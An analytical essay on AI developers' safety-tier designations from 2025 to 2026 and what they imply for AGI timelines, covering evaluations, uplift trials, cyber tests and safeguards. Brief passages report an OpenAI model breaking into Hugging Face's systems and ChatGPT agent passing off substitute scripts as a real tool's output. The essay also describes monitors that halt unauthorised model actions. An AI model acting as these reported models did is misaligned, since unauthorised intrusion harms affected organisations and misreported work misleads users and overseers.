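# What AI Safety Level Activations and High-Risk Designations Say About Progress Toward AGI

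## What safety tiers are, and what AGI forecasts are about

A safety tier is a level that an AI developer defines in its own policy to determine how strongly it must safeguard a model. The developer describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and commits to adding protections once a model has, or might have, that ability. The best-known tiers are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) was OpenAI's first announcement of a model at Critical, a level the model reached for its skill at breaking into computer systems.

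Some forecasters, journalists and policymakers read these announcements as evidence of how close we are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Whether an announcement should change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive depends on what a company has to find before it moves a model to a higher safety tier, and on what the AGI forecast is about.

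### How a model ends up in a tier

Anthropic first used ASL-3 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The procedure starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a catastrophe with a model's help, how they would do it, and which missing skill currently stops them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic worried about people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Many people have this training, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger if a model supplied the expertise these people lack.

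A capability threshold is based on the threat model and describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold was the ability to "significantly help" such people make or obtain a weapon and use it. A higher one covered help to state weapons programmes, and two more covered automating AI research. Anthropic was still studying cyberattacks and had not set a threshold for them.

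Testing had two stages. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved as much as they would with four times the training compute, or if six months of better fine-tuning and prompting methods had accumulated. This check is the part of the procedure that takes something like general progress into account, and it affects only when Anthropic runs the full assessment. In the full assessment, testers used versions of the model without safety training, since that training could hide the model's abilities. They also had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have, and to guess how much results would improve before the next round of tests.

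Staff then wrote up the case that the model was still far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case was sound. If Anthropic could not show this, it committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A footnote to this rule says there may be a substantial period when no model has been shown to be close to a threshold, but the company adopts the higher safeguards because it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

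The last step is to apply the safeguards. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used "ASL" for sets of safeguards and no longer for models as well. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires layered defences that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. The ASL-3 security standard protects the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it, against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. While putting the safeguards in place, Anthropic also had to retest the model to confirm that it did not need ASL-4.

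The lower weapons threshold required both ASL-3 standards, while the lower AI research threshold required only the security standard, plus a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Someone who hears only that a model "is ASL-3" therefore doesn't know which ability was at issue.

### High, Critical and the CCLs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same basic structure, with two named levels, High and Critical. OpenAI applies them in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A High model needs strong safeguards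 against misuse before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends a decision, relying on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. It may order deeper studies first.

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in its Frontier Safety Framework, first issued in 2024. A CCL is a level of ability in a single risk domain at which a model, without countermeasures, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests designed to alert it before a model reaches a CCL, so that it has time to prepare.

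Other developers have written similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists their recurring features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These include plans for halting development and a commitment to tests that do not underestimate a model's capabilities, though METR adds that each policy is unique.

### Precautionary and confirmed designations

A developer may raise safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. A safety tier designation is confirmed if the developer has concluded that the model crossed the threshold, and precautionary if it has concluded only that it cannot rule this out. The safeguards may be identical in both cases, but the evidence behind them differs a good deal.

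Astra went through both stages in under four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. In later expert-led trials, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. Outsiders therefore knew in August only that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, and did not learn what the model could do until September.

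It is hard to show that a model falls below a threshold, partly for reasons outside the model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release. A test may also become too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely good. A company can then be unable to rule a threshold out before it has good evidence that the model has crossed it, and Anthropic acknowledges in its footnote that this could last a long time.

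### Which policies are in force

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, the latest as of August 2026, took effect on 8 July 2026. The company still promises to maintain its "ASL-3 protections" or better, but it now organises its recommendations around written arguments for safety instead of AI Safety Levels, so its future announcements may not include a higher ASL number. It also separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

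One of the new thresholds depends on how a system is used as much as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could reach this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without making the model more capable.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra possibly at that level, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same day, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era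 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

The Critical designation came two weeks later, under the old thresholds. For its framework, OpenAI linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 post that introduced version 2. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors models from research to release, but it is not titled a Preparedness Framework. No third version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, which leaves version 2 in force.

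Version 2 contains no finished standard of safeguards for Critical models, but it commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified one. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in blog posts. Because of the delay, outsiders have no previously published standard to check them against.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. It does not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new document.

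Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025. It was the second revision that year, so a newer version may already have replaced it.

### What an AGI forecast is a forecast of

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that answers exam questions very well but cannot do a job does not qualify, and neither does one that does the work well only under close supervision.

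In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on performance and generality. Performance has five steps above "no AI": emerging, competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow (a defined set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). They placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general step, "emerging AGI", and rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman but narrow. They think many older ideas of AGI correspond best to the general "competent" step. The looser definition given at the start, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, is close to that step and, unlike the charter's definition, doesn't require autonomy.

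A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. A forecaster might give a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, 50% by 2033 and 85% by 2060, with the remainder for later dates or never. Newspapers tend to report only the middle figure. The choice of milestone can matter more than any other part of the forecast. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The respondents gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that, by 2116, every occupation would be fully automatable. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between such similar milestones shows why any AGI date should be quoted with its definition.

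A tier announcement gives a forecaster reason to shift probability between possible AGI dates only if a company is more likely to make it when AGI is close than when it is far off, and only if the forecaster had not already accounted for the underlying progress.

### Two kinds of scale

A safety tier specifies what safeguards a model needs, while a level of AGI describes how broadly able a system is. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. Researchers call this kind of difference uplift, and they measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Definitions of AGI instead compare the system itself with skilled people. A model that is mediocre by expert standards can still provide large uplift to a novice who started out knowing very little.

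Safety tiers are also narrower than AGI. One dangerous ability is enough to put a model in a higher tier, whereas AGI requires competence at most things. OpenAI designated Astra Critical for its ability to find and exploit software flaws, and that threshold does not cover drafting contracts or running a laboratory. OpenAI also tracks only abilities that meet five conditions: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit. A model could improve greatly at accounting, teaching or translation, which all count towards AGI on the charter's definition, but those gains alone would not bring it closer to a threshold.

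Safety tiers could still be related to progress toward AGI in practice. The training that makes a model better at attacking software may also improve many of its other abilities, in which case a tier would be a rough sign of general progress, even though nobody designed it as one. The thresholds for AI research are more closely related to AGI than the others, since they compare models with professional researchers and concern work that could speed up every other kind of AI progress.

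People interpret the announcements in four main ways. Some think AGI is near, because companies keep finding that their models have reached levels of ability the companies had described as distant dangers. Others treat the numbered levels as a scale of intelligence, with each step measurably closer to the human level. Sceptics say the announcements reflect a company's caution about a few narrow dangers and carry almost no information about general ability. A fourth group thinks only the AI research thresholds are relevant to AGI, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could itself make AGI arrive sooner.

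## What the companies announced, from May 2025 to late 2026

All four interpretations are based on a few events. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached, or might have reached, a level of ability in biological weapons or cyberattacks that required stronger safeguards. In nearly every case, the company said it did not know whether the model had reached that level. The main exception is OpenAI's decision on Astra in September 2026.

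### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 but applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because of the company's lower weapons threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections.

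According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next most advanced model would get ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards running before it needed them, and it expected to have to fix problems in the first version. The date of the first ASL-3 announcement therefore reflects this plan as well as a test result.

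Anthropic published the results in its *System Card* (2025), the testing and safety document released with the two models. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability but a high score does not show that it has one. Showing that a model has the ability takes "rule-in" tests, which are harder to run and usually involve trials with human participants.

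Anthropic did run one trial with people, giving groups of 8–10 up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 11 to 13 points. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. Sonnet 3.7's factor was 1.53, based on an earlier round that Deloitte regraded.

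Anthropic had set two reference points for this trial: uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That caution is understandable, because the groups were so small that the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 if both scores lay at the edges of their margins. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical error, and Anthropic regarded a written exercise as a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, hands-on skill and persistence.

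Results on the other biological tests were mixed. In two long virology tasks, the model had to work through the steps of obtaining and designing a virus by itself. Anthropic took a score above 80% to mean that the model had the ability and a score below 50% to mean that it didn't. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer useful because Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on it. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but that many attackers would still have failed because of its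 mistakes.

The published evidence for this "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" designation is almost entirely biological. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration helped assess nuclear and radiological risks, but those results are not public.

Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, a level it associated with substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. On tests of creative biology and computational biology, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and neither model could complete the tasks consistently. Expert testers thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help specialists much in developing new kinds of weapon. However, Anthropic described its ASL-4 threat model as preliminary.

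Anthropic considered Sonnet 4 more capable than Sonnet 3.7 in general, and it improved on some of the biological tasks, but the gains were too small to change its tier. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day, and both were better than their predecessor, but it applied different standards to them because of their results in one domain.

The changes for Opus 4 were mostly invisible to users. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. It offered rewards to anyone who found a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards. It also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Vetted organisations with a legitimate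 need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It does not appear to have announced a conclusion. In November 2026, eighteen months after the release, the announcement still included the words "not yet determined".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach the same point in biology

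OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and prepare documents on a user's behalf. It treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

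ChatGPT agent's test scores did not jump. OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level even if no single one looked important. ChatGPT agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and no better than its predecessors on a virology test. It performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on cybersecurity tests and stayed below High in that category.

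Outside experts were more impressed by what the model could do with search. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave it ten very hard biology questions that required finding obscure publications. The model answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found that when the model failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. Seven other specialists spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and some of the model's wrong details could have wasted months of even a semi-experienced person's work.

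OpenAI had been preparing for this designation for some weeks. In June 2025, according to its later account, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, adding security controls and bringing in outside experts as its models approached High capability in biology. It activated the full set of safeguards for that level with ChatGPT agent, and has treated its main models the same way since.

Google DeepMind published its finding two weeks later, on 1 August 2025, in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for harder reasoning, showed enough knowledge in some weapons scenarios to reach the "alert threshold" of the company's early-warning tests. A model reaches the corresponding CCL if it substantially increases the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. The company had not decided whether Deep Think met that standard,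 and wrote "more evaluation needed" in its results table.

The evidence was again a mix of test questions and expert opinion. Deep Think outscored the best earlier Gemini model on every multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Google DeepMind regards that knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for an attack. On open-ended questions, specialists often got more detailed answers than before, and some answers were more precise and potentially usable. In response, Google DeepMind trained the model and set up its systems to withhold dangerous answers, monitored use, and closed or limited abusive accounts. Its security for the model's weights already met the level its framework required.

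The same card shows that a model can reach an alert threshold without receiving a designation. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, as the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had. In one set of challenges, it solved 73 of the 76 easy ones, all 13 of medium difficulty and 3 of the 13 hard ones. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had met neither of the company's cyber CCLs, and it responded with mitigations and more frequent testing. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's document for a later model, also lists the cyber alert threshold as reached and the CCL as not reached.

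Google DeepMind (2025) later updated its framework announcement to say that, from 17 April 2026, version 3.1 includes another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. A headline that a Gemini model has "reached a threshold" could now refer to an alert, a tracked level or a CCL.

### The first High rating in cybersecurity

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025, it rated the model below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

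OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks. The model could do so by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful security flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that the company used as warning signs. One uses professional-level hacking puzzles, and another uses known types of flaw in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, requires the model to carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

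GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, though most of its improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was on Cyber Range. The two models scored the same on the puzzles, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% against 87% on the web applications. On Cyber Range it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries, so the 80% pass rate doesn't show how reliably it succeeded. The simulated networks also lacked the active defences and clutter of real ones.

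Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, got less consistent results. The model's success rate on simulated network attacks was 86%, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 72%, down from 75%. It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of long, multi-stage operations. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High ability, but was acting because it could not rule that out.

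According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex on X as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The designation was precautionary, but someone who read only his post would have thought it was confirmed.

OpenAI began monitoring for risky cyber activity and redirecting some of it to a less capable model. It also started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which required users who often relied on the model for sensitive security work to verify their identity to keep its full abilities. OpenAI wanted defenders to benefit from the same skills that worried it, so it applied these controls only to sensitive uses.

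### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company announced its conclusion, reached the night before, that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold. It had assessed its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

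To tighten security, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and encrypted its weights. It also began automatically monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

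On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger slowdown. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

The tier was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI cited both the break-in at Hugging Face by another of its models and the preliminary evidence about Astra. In September it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. Only the measures specific to Astra, such as stricter isolation and monitoring of every use of the model with tools, clearly followed from the August finding.

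Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, but in its own post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

### The September decision

OpenAI reached its conclusion on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. It had resumed the large training run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence from automated tests, trials supervised by OpenAI's experts, and outside testing by Irregular.

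Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because the model seemed to have memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another new test, based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

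In the expert trials, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and standard research tools. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra produced a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded against a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names and reported the flaws to the maintainers.

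Irregular's results are evidence of a large improvement, but they match the wording of the threshold less closely. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It also solved nine of ten long, multi-stage challenges at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none on the same test in February. However, Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts let it use the web and up to 64 helper agents, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

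The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI has described two successes against such systems in detail. Its conclusion depends on judging that the same ability would work on many others, which is reasonable given the automated tests. The trials are much stronger evidence than anything behind the earlier designations, because Astra did what the threshold describes, at least twice. However, no outside body certified OpenAI's conclusion.

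OpenAI still treated Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. On one of them, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, against a threshold of 80%. It passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI does this to avoid underestimating a model that has learned to decline dangerous questions.

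OpenAI ruled out Critical for Astra in biology, where the concern is that a model could help experts create new threats. Astra fell short on all four current tests. On one, which involves predicting how altered viral shells will behave, it scored 0.528, compared with Sol's 0.529, despite having advanced so far in cybersecurity. Astra also remained below High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI released Astra to the public despite its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests that used known tricks for getting round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with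 59% for Sol. A new system also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that this could sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### The announcements in date order

| Date | Model | Domain and level | Status | Main evidence | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: ASL-3 | Precautionary | 2.53 times uplift in a planning trial; mixed biological test scores | Classifiers, jailbreak rewards, stronger protection of weights |
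| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry: High | Precautionary | Small gains over earlier models; expert testing | Full safeguards for High |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: Uplift Level 1 | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided | Higher knowledge scores; expert review | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring, account limits |
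| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, after Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Cybersecurity: Uplift Level 1 | Alert threshold reached; CCL not reached | Most easy and medium challenges solved, few hard ones | Mitigations, more frequent testing |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity: High | Precautionary | Passed all three warning tests | Monitoring, identity checks for sensitive work |
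| 7 August 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity: Critical | Precautionary | A few days of internal tests; expert assessments | Isolation, universal monitoring, some work paused |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity: Critical | Confirmed by OpenAI | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Release with restricted access to advanced cyber abilities |

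## The view that the announcements show AGI is near

In September 2023, Anthropic's first policy described ASL-3 as the "next level of risk" beyond the models of the time, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Less than two years later, the company released a model under ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI set a threshold for models that could break into well-defended systems without human help, and in September 2026 it concluded that Astra had met it. If companies keep reaching levels they recently treated as distant, AI may be moving quickly towards AGI, and each announcement could mark a step along the way.

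It is hard to find a named forecaster who has cited ASL-3, High or Critical as a reason to expect AGI sooner, so the best case for the view comes mostly from what the companies have said and done.

### Thresholds written in advance

A company that launches a model can choose which results to publicise. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI published dozens of scores for Astra but left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. A threshold set in advance leaves less room for such selection. OpenAI published the current wording of its Critical threshold in April 2025, more than sixteen months before deciding that Astra had met it. Scientists register predictions before an experiment for much the same reason, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

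OpenAI has encouraged people to see its tiers as markers of progress. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be at the Critical tier, it wrote that its framework had "already guided us through other capability transitions" and gave biology in June 2025 as the example.

A company that sets a threshold still only commits to act if a model gains some ability, without forecasting when that will happen or how likely it is. OpenAI's threshold would have been just as sound if models had taken until 2040 to reach it. The crossing shows that the danger was realistic, but it shows that progress was fast only to someone who had expected it to take longer. A person who in 2025 expected Critical hacking ability around 2032 should be surprised, and might reasonably ask which other abilities will arrive sooner than they expect.

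OpenAI correctly predicted two of its own High designations. It warned in June 2025 that its models were nearing High capability in biology, and in November that they would soon reach it in cybersecurity. Within three months of each warning, it treated a model as High in that area. But these predictions looked only a few weeks or months ahead, and OpenAI itself decided whether they had come true. In both cases, it concluded only that it could not rule out High capability.

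Anthropic's levels are harder to use as predictions because "ASL-3" did not mean quite the same thing in 2025 as it had in 2023. The company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely found that the policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" included in the original promise. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. Lovely accepted that companies should update their policies as they learn more, but said Anthropic had not made the change clear enough. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity works better as a prediction because its wording stayed the same from April 2025 until Astra met it.

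Even in that case, the expectation that came true was about hacking. None of OpenAI's thresholds describes a system that outperforms people at most work, so crossing one could not confirm a prediction about AGI.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

AI companies know things about their models that nobody else does, because they test versions that have not learned to refuse dangerous requests and can see results months before a release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in May 2025 that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (quoted in Lovely). When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that an unprotected version could give novices advice closer to that of a subject expert. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) includes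 his post. Outsiders can therefore learn something from an announcement based on such tests that public benchmarks do not show.

For almost four weeks beginning in August 2026, OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical was among the best public evidence of what Astra could do. In September the company published its test results, which gave forecasters far more information than the announcement had. Anyone who changed their forecast in August because of the announcement, and again in September because of the test results, would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

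The private tests behind a tier are also tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI has separate internal evidence about general progress, which its staff sometimes describe. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, told reporters that tests during the first stage of Astra's training suggested a bigger jump in capability than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had made over its predecessors (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). His statement is more relevant to AGI than the Critical designation is, but outsiders cannot check it either.

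The public results on the jump from Sol to Astra are mixed. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives Astra a score of 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But on OpenAI's test of recently disclosed software flaws, Astra's success rate was 39%, compared with 5.5% for Sol. The move from High to Critical gives a fair idea of the gain on the software test but no idea of how small the gain on the index was. The index is only one measure, though, and Astra made much larger gains on some other general tests.

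### What the cost of an announcement shows

Outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a good benchmark score because it helps a company sell its model. Moving to a higher safety tier, however, places a burden on the company. Economists call this a costly signal, which is believable because someone who did not mean it would have little reason to accept the burden.

Because OpenAI treated Astra as Critical, it released the model more slowly, isolated it more strictly and took on costly monitoring. The safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI also accepted that the restrictions would block some work by people defending their own systems. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates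 to their leading models in the week of Astra's release, so it was a bad time for OpenAI to restrict its product without a reason.

This is good evidence that OpenAI believed its finding. It would be odd for a company to accept delays and annoy customers over a hacking ability it thought its model lacked.

The burdens that the tier imposed are smaller than they first appear, though. OpenAI made many of the changes at least partly because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. It also had a business reason to start with a few customers. A spokesperson said the limited release would give the company time to expand its computing capacity, because Astra was "a very large model" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI planned to offer the model to paying subscribers within days and give approved defenders a less restricted version within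 weeks.

A high tier can also be good publicity. In its safety overview, OpenAI called Astra its most capable widely released model in one sentence and its first Critical model in the next. A company that wants help finding flaws in its own software may see a Critical rating as a recommendation. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that benefit came close to making up for the delay, but the possible benefit weakens the assumption that a company would never want a higher tier than its model warranted.

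Even if the signal is completely honest, it shows only that the company fears a particular kind of harm. A system that could find software flaws and do nothing else would need the same isolation, monitoring and access limits as Astra. A model that did most office work better than people, but knew little about hacking or biology, might need none of these safeguards, though it would be much closer to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

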